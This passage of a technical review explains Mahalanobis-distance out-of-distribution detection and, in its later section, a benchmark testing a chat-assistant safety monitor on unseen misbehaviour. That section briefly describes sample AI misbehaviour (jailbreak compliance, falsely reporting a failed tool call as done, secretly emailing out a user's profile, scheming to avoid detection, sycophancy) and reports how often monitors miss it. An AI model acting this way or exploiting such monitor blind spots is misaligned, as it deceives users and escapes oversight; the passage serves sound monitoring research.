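*f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖*.

The developer first scales each reference vector to length 1, then estimates the class means and covariance from the scaled vectors. The developer scales the vectors of new images the same way before scoring them, so only a vector's direction affects its score.

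In the example above, the second feature of the normalised reference vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The table compares the grey square with a typical photograph.

| | Photograph | Grey square |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (10, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Length | 10.05 | 0.5 |
| Squared distance before | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Normalised vector | (0.995, 0.100) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Squared distance after | 1.0 | over 60 |

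The grey square's second feature alone now contributes (0.8 / 0.1)² = 64, so the detector flags it easily.

Müller and Hein tried the repair on 44 ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the missed-OOD rate fell for 41 of them, and the mean over all 44 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Most of these datasets accidentally include some pictures of ImageNet categories, so the NINCO results are cleaner:

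| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Missed on NINCO, original | Missed on NINCO, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT, first fine-tuning recipe | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT, second fine-tuning recipe | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Mean of all 44 | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Even the best NINCO result in the study, 18.4% for ConvNeXtV2-L, means that nearly one in five unfamiliar photographs is not flagged. The average detector misses more than two in five.

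The two ViT rows come from the same pretrained network, fine-tuned with recipes that differed only in details such as the learning rate and how images were altered during training. The second recipe slightly improved classification accuracy but more than doubled the original detector's missed-OOD rate. A detector may therefore stop working after a round of fine-tuning, even if classification accuracy improves.

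### What normalisation loses

Normalisation makes all vectors that point the same way identical. The vectors (10, 1) and (1, 0.1) both become (0.995, 0.100), so an input that is unusual only in its length becomes undetectable. In the rescaling experiment, doubling the lengths of OOD vectors made every one of them detectable, but doing so would have no effect after normalisation. NINCO photographs often have unusually long vectors, so normalisation removes useful information along with the misleading variation.

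The first ViT's lengths varied little to begin with, so normalisation had little to correct, which may be why that model got slightly worse. A larger ViT trained with the same recipe also got worse on the five-dataset average, from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third exception was ResNet-50, an older type of network, which worsened from 49.5% to 52.0% on that average but improved on NINCO.

The results on plain-coloured images are also mixed. Normalisation reduced the number of failed tests from 10 to 0 for SwinV2-B, but 20 of the 39 classifiers in Müller and Hein's full list still failed at least one test. One of them, ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet, failed 15 tests, down from 16. Because normalisation removes differences in vector length, the remaining failures must occur because the plain images' vectors point in directions that the detector scores as ordinary. Of the 20 classifiers, 16 were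 trained only on the 1,000-category ImageNet, which suggests that broader pretraining helps, although the networks also differ in other ways.

### Feature geometry and adjustable normalisation

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) varies the strength of normalisation by dividing each vector *z* by a power of its length, *z / ‖z‖^β*. Setting *β* = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and *β* = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. For two vectors with lengths 16 and 4, *β* = 0.5 produces lengths of 4 and 2, which keeps some of the difference. A negative value increases the difference, so *β* = −0.5 produces lengths of 64 and 8.

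The best value varied widely from one model to another, and also from one OOD dataset to another. A developer who has no OOD examples needs some other way to choose it, so Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the in-distribution features that would predict how well the detector works. They settled on two:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality, *m*, is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. If the points near it form a flat sheet, doubling the search radius takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in *m* dimensions it takes in about 2ᵐ times as many. They estimated *m* from each point's 50 nearest neighbours.
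- The spectral slope, *s*, describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from the largest principal direction to the smallest. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, in order of size. A steep slope means that most of the variation within a class lies in a few directions.

Models with a smaller product *m*|*s*| tended to have a lower missed-OOD rate. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 in their conference slides. Classification accuracy was a much poorer predictor, and a model that was over 10 percentage points more accurate than another often detected OOD images no better.

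The models also differed in which directions were useful. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that low-variance directions contributed most to detection in a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the newer study, one ViT fitted this pattern. Some other models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

To choose *β* for a particular model, Janiak and colleagues compute *m*|*s*| for values from −2 to 2 and pick the most pronounced peak or trough inside that range. It is usually a peak, which is odd because smaller products were better when they compared different models. They acknowledge that a pattern across models may not identify the best setting within one, and they connect the turning point to how much the detector's scores vary among in-distribution images. But their formula for predicting this variation matched it only moderately well,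 with a median rank correlation of 0.54 within models, so the rule for choosing *β* is better supported by its results than by this explanation.

Those results are a modest improvement. Over 12 models and five OOD datasets, the average missed-OOD rate was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen *β*. About 70% of the chosen *β*'s gain over full normalisation came from two ViTs. Full normalisation had raised their rates from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen *β* brought them back to 35.8% and 25.3%. The method helped mainly by avoiding normalisation for models that didn't benefit from it. On the two near-OOD datasets, the method still missed 57.8% of images.

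Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use similar measurements to choose between detectors. They measure neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pack each class tightly around its mean and to space the means evenly. A simple statistical model uses eight such measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors that should work well. They trained this model on one type of network, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. Using the best detector on each shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55–80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. However, a practitioner would not know which detector on the shortlist was best.

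### Checks on a new model

Someone who wants to use a Mahalanobis score with a new model can find many of these problems before release. The first three checks below need no realistic OOD examples:

1. Run black, single-colour and noise images through the detector, and count how many it accepts. It is also worth computing the score of the zero vector, which requires no images at all. If that score is below the threshold, the detector will accept anything sufficiently close to the origin.
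2. Draw artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compare their lengths with the real ones. Then plot length against score for reference images that played no part in the fitting. If the real lengths vary much more and the scores rise with them, normalisation will probably help.
3. Count false alarms separately for each class, or for each known user group. A detector that flags 5% of inputs overall may flag far more from one group.
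4. Collect some realistic unfamiliar inputs, including ones that resemble the reference data, and compare the missed-OOD rates with and without normalisation.

Fine-tuning changes the features, so developers have to repeat all four checks on each new version of the model. Müller and Hein studied only images, as did Janiak and colleagues, so the developer of a chat assistant would have to find out whether the same patterns hold for text. An empty message or a single repeated character might be the text counterpart of a black image.

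The fourth check takes the most work, but the others can't replace it. In Müller and Hein's experiments, ResNet-152 passed all 17 tests on synthetic images, with and without normalisation, but its detector missed 64.9% of the photographs in NINCO without normalisation and 46.5% with it.

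## New categories that a classifier cannot tell from old ones

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on three CIFAR-10 categories, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it images of dogs. The classifier correctly labelled 95% of test images from its own categories. But the Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from those images, with an AUROC of 0.537.

The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A network can tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck by its fur, eyes or legs, and dogs have all of these. Training rewards only correct labels, so it would not have rewarded the network for learning a feature that separates cats from dogs, such as muzzle shape.

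When two animals have the same feature vector, any score computed from that vector is the same for both, even if the vector is normalised first. The classifier's confidence is also the same, because it is computed from the same features. In a similar experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

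Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from missing features in four networks trained on ImageNet. They took the feature vectors of ImageNet photographs and of OOD images, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. They call this classifier an oracle, because a real detector never gets labelled OOD examples. The oracle's AUROC on fresh images estimates the best result that any detector could get from those features, and they call the shortfall from 1 irreducible. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets. (A more flexible oracle might do somewhat better than a linear one, so the shortfall is an estimate and not a proven limit.)

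Other errors come from irrelevant features, which vary in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar images and so add only random variation to the distance. The 1,023 unchanged directions in the earlier Gaussian example had this effect. To measure it, Li and colleagues found the principal directions of the familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

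Suppose, as a made-up example, that the plain distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the best directions raise it to 0.86, and the oracle reaches 0.90. The plain distance then falls 0.25 short of a perfect score. Missing features account for 0.10 of that shortfall, irrelevant features for 0.11, and other causes for 0.04.

A developer can't make this selection before release because it requires the OOD images. The selection also doesn't work for other images. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of new categories that resemble ImageNet's, made detection worse for photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

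Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in text. In one test, Balachandran trained a language model to sort posts from several newsgroups, leaving out one about Macintosh hardware. Detectors that had seen only the familiar newsgroups reached AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60 on the Macintosh posts, while a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and Macintosh posts reached 0.88. Most of the information needed to tell them apart was therefore present, but the detectors had no way to identify it without labelled examples.

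The same paper shows that a badly built test can give detectors low scores for correctly recognizing familiar inputs. In one set of scanned documents, memos were labeled OOD although the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference set included them. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.56, and another detector had 0.33, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and refitted everything, the AUROCs rose to 0.94 and 0.91.

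Another idea is to give the classifier an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans there, but it often failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. The extra category worked only for things similar to its training examples.

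### Subtracting the distance to one overall Gaussian

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tried to reduce the effect of irrelevant features without using OOD data. Their relative Mahalanobis distance starts with the usual squared distance to the nearest class mean. It then subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the classes:

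*R(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ) − (f(x) − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (f(x) − μ₀)*.

Here *μ₀* and *S₀* are the mean and covariance of the whole dataset. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel.

A simulation in the paper shows the effect. Two classes have 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means are −1 and 1 on the first feature and 0 on all the others. The OOD inputs come from two new classes, whose means on the first feature are −3 and 3. The first feature alone separates old and new almost perfectly, because an input at 3 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. But that distance adds only 64 to a score that has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45.

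The table compares two inputs that this simulation could produce. The familiar input happens to vary a little more than average on the other 1,023 features, and the new input a little less.

| | Familiar input | New category |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 1 | 3 |
| Its contribution to the class distance | 0 | 64 |
| Contribution of the other 1,023 features | 1,060 | 980 |
| **Plain score** | **1,060** | **1,044** |
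| Distance to the overall Gaussian | 1,060.9 | 988.5 |
| **Relative score** | **−0.9** | **55.5** |

The plain score ranks the familiar input as more unusual, and the relative score reverses the order. Over the whole simulation, the AUROC was 0.83 with the plain score and 1.00 with the relative score.

The improvement depends on new categories differing from old ones in the same features that distinguish the old ones from each other. Suppose a new category is ordinary in the first feature but shifts by the same eight standard deviations in the second, where the old classes all have the same mean. Both distances then rise by 64, so the change cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The plain distance would still have an AUROC of 0.83, but the relative distance would fall to 0.5.

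On real data, this assumption often helps. In a test on bacterial DNA with 10 familiar classes and 60 new ones, Ren and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69. With a Wide ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The CIFAR-10 images stood out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found low-variance directions more useful for detecting house numbers, which is further evidence that the best directions depend on what is new.

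Much of the gain disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on the familiar classes. Before fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 on requests to a digital assistant, using features from the language model BERT. After fine-tuning, both distances reached 0.98. The DNA test was an exception, where the plain distance reached 0.56 and the relative one 0.72.

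Li and colleagues reply that the relative distance still uses only in-distribution data, so it can't identify which features will matter. When they tested it on ImageNet-OOD, it helped with the older ResNets but made little difference with vision transformers, and sometimes made detection worse. In every case, the plain distance did better when they used the OOD images to choose its directions. The relative distance also can't separate the dogs from the cats, because identical vectors give identical values for both terms.

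### A Bayesian argument for the relative score

Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2026) give the best theoretical defence of the relative distance in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. They show that, under certain assumptions, it approximately estimates the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, as Li and colleagues had called for methods to do.

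They use a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that always leaves some probability for a category nobody has seen. Each known category is a Gaussian cluster, and the cluster means themselves follow a broader Gaussian. When a new input arrives, the model compares two explanations:

- The input belongs to known category *k*. The weight of this explanation is the number of training examples in *k* times the density of the input under that cluster.
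- The input belongs to a new category. Its weight is a constant, *α*, times the density of the input averaged over all the places where a new cluster might be.

The log-odds that the input belongs to some known category are then a score minus a threshold that depends on *α*. Linderman and colleagues prove that this score closely follows the negative of the relative distance when the clusters share a covariance, are equally large, contain many examples each, and are narrow compared with the gaps between them.

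Earlier, Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores led to the idea of dividing by a background density, which requires an assumption about what anomalies look like. The relative distance makes this assumption implicitly by using the overall Gaussian as the background. The Bayesian model explicitly assumes that the means of new categories are scattered in feature space the way those of the old categories are. That seems reasonable for a new species in a collection of birds, but it is harder to justify for a new group of users, who may differ in ways unrelated to the existing categories.

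The model can also relax the assumption that all classes share a covariance, which did not hold for the ImageNet features Linderman and colleagues examined. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.790 for the plain distance, 0.800 for the relative distance and 0.810 for the best of their new models. But that model classified 76.5% of familiar images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the relative distance. The relative distance helped far more on CIFAR-100, raising the near-OOD AUROC from 0.589 to 0.802.

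The Bayesian account therefore answers the complaint that the score is unrelated to the right question, but it doesn't restore information the network has discarded, because the model's probabilities depend on the same feature vectors.

### Features from broader pretraining

The network in the dog experiment was trained on only three categories. Defenders of feature-based detection can reply, with good evidence, that developers could instead use a model pretrained on a large and varied collection. Such a model has probably learned to tell dogs from cats, whatever categories the developer later chooses.

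In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested the pretrained language model RoBERTa without training it further. When the unfamiliar text came from a different source, detection was nearly perfect, with a missed-OOD rate of 0% for most pairs of datasets. When they split one collection of news articles into familiar and new categories, the result reversed. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the familiar categories.

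| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a test of inference | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews from another dataset | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |

The pretrained model placed all the news articles in a single tight cluster, with an average angle of about 3 degrees between category means. Fine-tuning increased that angle to about 89 degrees. This helped separate new categories of news, but fine-tuning also weakened the detection of new sources.

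The failure at 0.550 came partly from the Mahalanobis distance itself. Uppaal and colleagues also tried a score based on the distance to nearby training examples, which reached 0.816 with the same pretrained features, so the features did contain information about the difference.

Newer and larger models do much better. Barkley and colleagues tested DINOv3, a family of vision models, without fine-tuning. The one-Gaussian score's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.864 with the smallest version to 0.970 with the largest. In the 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues got 0.838 with a similar one-Gaussian score on a classifier trained from scratch.

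The pattern also holds when the task is to spot requests outside a digital assistant's range. The one-Gaussian score had an AUROC of 0.79 with BERT and 0.90 with Qwen3-4B, a more recent language model. A company could run this check before the model starts to write its answer, since the features are already available by then.

These results show that Li and colleagues' objection is strongest when a network's features come from learning only its own categories. Features from broad pretraining capture many more differences, and a simple distance measure can often detect them. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many categories.

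But they found that performance on hard cases improved slowly. The largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best standard score also fell well short of the oracle at every model size. DINOv3 is newer, but we can't infer its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD from high AUROCs on other datasets.

Another difficulty is that the test images may not be new to the model. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues found that detection jumped suddenly for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while classification accuracy barely changed. They measured detection using the classifier's confidence, not the Mahalanobis distance. For those models, the images were OOD only relative to the fine-tuning categories. A model pretrained on much of the internet has probably seen most categories in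 the standard benchmarks, so success on those benchmarks is weaker evidence that it can detect categories it has never seen.

*ICONIC-444* (2026) tested out-of-distribution detectors on specialised industrial images. Three detectors based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, generally did worse than detectors built for the task. CLIP also had trouble classifying images from the familiar categories, which suggests that its pretraining had not covered the fine differences between them.

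### Traits that training leaves out

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, extend the objection to models that learn without labels. Such a model still has a training task, for example recognising that two altered images come from the same photograph. Suppose an image has two independent parts, *x₁* and *x₂*, and the task depends only on *x₁*. Yang and colleagues prove that if the features *z* keep no more information than the task needs, then

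*I(x₂; z) = 0*,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The features then reveal nothing about *x₂*, and no detector based on them can notice a change in it. Choosing different reference images doesn't help, because *x₁* and *x₂* are independent.

Real networks usually keep some information that their task doesn't need, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Yang and colleagues argue that detection is also unreliable when a network keeps only a little of this information. In one of their examples, a network trained on unlabeled images had to detect unfamiliar facial expressions. Its features depended only weakly on the eyebrows and mouth, and detection failed.

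Yang and colleagues also explain why benchmarks can hide the problem. If the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different datasets, a detector can succeed by noticing differences in background or style. They therefore split the categories of a single dataset at random, so that the images are otherwise alike. Existing label-free methods failed when the categories depended on features that the methods' training task didn't require.

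The same thing can happen with a user group. Suppose the company in the earlier example trains a small network to sort customer messages into billing, technical problems and account settings. Its reference messages come from adults, and then teenagers start to use the service. Their spelling and mentions of school might reveal their age to a careful reader, but sorting the messages doesn't require this information, so the network may give a teenager's billing question almost the same features as an adult's. The detector will then accept both.

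Unlike the cases in which the message leaves out the user's country or state of health, here the message contains the information but the features omit it. Whether that matters depends on what the company does next. The teenager's question still goes to the right department, but an automatic reply offering credit could be unsuitable.

Detectors can be poor at recognising groups of people in intensive care records. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested 24 detectors, including the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, on two large patient databases. The underlying models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. With patients over 70 as the reference group and younger patients as the OOD group, every detector performed close to chance. Results for ethnicity were also close to chance, but patients from the other database were easy to detect.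 A normalising flow, for example, had an AUROC of 0.50 for age, 0.61 for ethnicity and 1.00 for patients from the other database.

Missing features can't be the whole explanation, because the flow reads the medical measurements directly and not through a trained classifier. The measurements of older and younger patients probably overlap so much that it is hard to tell a patient's age group from one record. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that some traits are easier to detect. In one database, the best detectors reached about 0.80 when the reference patients had started in a cardiac unit and the others had started elsewhere. The age results show that a detector would give little warning if the predictions were worse for younger patients, but they don't measure how well the predictions work for those patients.

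Pooling many inputs can help when the groups overlap. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) compares whole sets of images, because detectors that score one image at a time can't find shifts between patient groups. The earlier test on ten people's messages uses the same logic. Pooling doesn't help when a trait has no effect on the features, because their average doesn't change either. If the teenagers ask about billing, technical problems and account settings in the same proportions as adults, even a thousand of their messages could look the same as adults' messages.

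The company can check for this by training its own oracle, a linear classifier that tells the features of teenagers' messages from those of adults' messages, and measuring its AUROC on held-out messages. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the company should look for the difference in another layer or another model. If the oracle separates the groups well but the detector doesn't, the features contain the difference, and the company can monitor the direction the oracle found. This check requires messages from teenagers, and once the company has them, reviewers can also judge directly how well the system handles them.

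## Swahili conversations and a language-model safety monitor

A company that monitors a chat assistant wants to catch harmful conversations, and it cares about unfamiliar ones mainly because they may be harmful. Feng and colleagues tested how well unfamiliarity indicates harm. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), measures how often a monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. It also includes 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, which show how monitoring affects a new group of users.

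Developers train guard models on such large safety collections that it is hard to find misbehaviour an existing model has never seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took users' messages from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. Another model then scored the results, which they sorted into safe and unsafe. They tested the guard on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from this set:

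- Jailbreaks: the user disguises a harmful request, for instance by encoding it, and the assistant complies.
- False reports about tools: the assistant invents a tool or hides a failure. In one example, a request to create a playlist returns an error and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool use: a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant also emails out the user's profile and conversation log.
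- Insecure code: the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- Scheming: the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- Controlling behaviour: the assistant steers the user towards harmful actions.

### Adding the two scores

The main results use Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, fine-tuned as a guard. Its output, *G*, is higher for conversations it considers more likely to be unsafe. For the detector, Feng and colleagues took the guard's own features at the last token of each conversation (a token is a word or part of a word). They fitted one Gaussian to the safe training conversations and used the Mahalanobis distance from it, *D*. The monitor adds the two:

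*S(x) = G(x) + λD(x)*.

The weight *λ* is necessary because typical distances are between 50 and 100, while the guard's outputs are much smaller. For any *λ*, the threshold is the value that 1% of the 2,160 safe, familiar test conversations exceed. Feng and colleagues chose the largest *λ* that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at that threshold. They used no OOD data to choose it, so the seven new kinds of misbehaviour remain a fair test.

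Suppose, with invented numbers, that *λ* is 0.1 and the threshold is 3.

| Conversation | *G* | *D* | *S* | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, familiar | −5 | 60 | 1 | No |
| Harmful, familiar | 4 | 65 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Harmful, unfamiliar | −3 | 90 | 6 | Yes |
| Safe, unfamiliar | −5 | 95 | 4.5 | Yes |

The guard labels both unfamiliar conversations safe. Using the distance overrides both labels, correctly for the harmful conversation but wrongly for the safe one.

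### Recall on unseen misbehaviour

The table gives the share of each kind of misbehaviour that three versions of the monitor caught.

| | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
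| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Average of all eight** | **38.8%** | **44.8%** | **45.7%** |
| **Average of the seven unseen kinds** | **31.3%** | **38.1%** | **39.2%** |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight rows, including the familiar kind. Excluding the familiar kind lowers recall by about seven points but slightly increases the improvement from adding the detectors. Even the best combination misses about three in five unseen cases.

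Perplexity, the other detector in the table, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the safe training conversations, so text unlike those conversations should have a higher perplexity.

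Because perplexity averages over tokens, it detects flattery well but false reports about tools poorly. For example, in a 200-token conversation with a perplexity of 5, flattery that made half the tokens a third as likely would raise the perplexity to 8.7. A false report that made five tokens a tenth as likely would raise it only to 5.3.

To see where the Mahalanobis distance helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger guard based on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along it, and adding the distance produced relative increases in recall of only 12% and 7% on them. This makes sense if the guard already judges conversations by their position on that line. Conversations about tools and code lay far from the line and had the largest relative gains.

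Those gains started from almost nothing, however. Recall on false reports about tools rose from 0.6% to 3.6%, and on insecure code from zero to 3.2%. Recall on jailbreaks rose far more in absolute terms, from 32.0% to 54.2%. Looking unusual on the plot rarely pushed a conversation over the threshold.

The size of the benefit also depends on the model and the threshold. A monitor that combined both detectors with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. But with the largest Gemma model, adding both detectors only raised recall from 40.4% to 40.8%. With Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis distance added about one point at a 0.5% false-alarm rate and 12 points at 2%.

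More varied training is an alternative to a detector. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 9B guard on every kind of misbehaviour except scheming, it caught 82% of scheming conversations, up from 37%. With the same approach, the guard caught only 2% of insecure code.

### False alarms on Swahili conversations

Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations from the familiar test set into Swahili. The content stayed the same, so any flag on the translations is a false alarm. The team kept the threshold that flags 1% of the familiar safe conversations.

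| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged | Average recall on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% | 44.8% |

The monitor used the Mahalanobis distance and flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation, but it missed 98% of the insecure code. A change of language evidently shifts the features much further than a security flaw does.

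As the last row shows, the false-alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the misbehaviour sets, when Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian. They conclude that developers can "very easily remove false positives" once they have checked that the flagged conversations are harmless, which would make a burst of false alarms from a new kind of conversation temporary.

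Twenty examples can matter among tens of thousands because a covariance is very sensitive to extreme points. Suppose the detector's data contain 10,000 English conversations, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations away in one direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 21, because each contributes a squared deviation of about 10,000. The standard deviation becomes 4.6, so Swahili conversations are only about 22 standard deviations away, and their squared distance in that direction falls from 10,000 to under 500.

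The same stretching makes the detector less sensitive to anything else unusual in that direction. In this simplified picture, the 20 examples make the detector less likely to flag Swahili conversations but give it no information about which ones are harmful.

The repair also has practical limits. The 7.6% false-alarm rate is still more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations. Machine-translated text may also differ from what Swahili speakers write. For example, one test conversation is a knock-knock joke that ends with a literal translation of "Orange you glad I didn't say banana?", a pun that works only in English. Real users may mix Swahili with English or use slang, and 20 translated examples may not cover this variation.

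### Harm in Swahili

MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test whether the guard would detect them. The guard's 0% false-alarm rate in Swahili could mean that it can distinguish harmless conversations from harmful ones, or that it labels everything in Swahili safe.

The same doubt applies to the repaired monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 Swahili conversations are harmful, and the monitor flags them at the same rate as safe ones. Before the repair, it would flag 98 of the 100, along with some 9,700 false alarms. After the repair, it would flag about 8. The recall figure in the table would not show this loss, because it comes from the original misbehaviour sets. The repaired monitor may catch many more than 8, but checking this requires harmful Swahili examples.

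Results for Hindi show that the worry is realistic. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three guard models on hate speech in eleven languages, including Hindi written in Latin letters but not Swahili. The guards missed between 40% and 77% of Hindi statements that were hateful without containing slurs or insults, more than in any other language. Each guard also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, so Hindi speakers would have looked the best treated if only false alarms had been measured. The researchers have ties to a company that sells harm-detection systems, though they tested none of its products.

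*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test for Swahili. It contains safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including 982 Swahili test prompts. A language model wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each local scenario, which keeps the topic the same while the intent changes. Native speakers checked the labels and corrected the machine translations.

Averaged over the ten languages, the Llama Guard and WildGuard models tended to miss harm, while other guard models tended to flag safe prompts. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of about 53% or lower (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct). A general language model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%, so a model can recognise much of this harm from the text. These prompts test detection of harmful requests, but the misbehaviour in MOOD is mostly in what the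 assistant does.

The assistant's own refusals can't be relied on to fill the gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists Swahili among the languages in which at least one tested model handled only about half the jailbreak attempts acceptably, and two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. By contrast, *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreaks for African languages, found the strongest explicit refusals in Swahili. Results for one assistant are therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

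### Detectors tested in several languages

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that flags prompts based on unfamiliarity alone. It uses about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. Three language models turn each prompt into a vector, and T3 compares nearest neighbours to measure how closely a new prompt fits among the safe ones. On a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, not including Swahili, T3's AUROC ranged from 0.977 to 0.982, while that of DuoGuard, a trained guard model, ranged from 0.825 to 0.992.

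Ganguly and colleagues see this consistency as evidence that harmful text looks unusual in the same way whatever its language. But they compared the harmful prompts in each language with the same held-out safe prompts, which come from the English collection. A detector that flagged every German prompt and no English one would have a perfect AUROC on the German test. T3 isn't only recognising foreign languages, since it did equally well on harmful English prompts. Its vectors may also place a German prompt near an English one with the same meaning. Still, the test can't show whether T3 would flag ordinary German prompts.

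MOOD's Swahili examples are therefore all safe, and the T3 test's German examples are all harmful. To find out whether a monitor recognises harm in a language, a company needs both safe and harmful examples in that language, preferably on the same topics.

Detection can look easier than it is when the safe and harmful examples differ in topic or source. When Ganguly and colleagues took both the safe and the harmful answers from HH-RLHF, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than guessing. They attribute this to the dataset, whose supposedly safe answers contain a lot of profanity. But a monitor will also have to handle harmless text with offensive language in real use, such as when someone quotes an insult to ask what it means.

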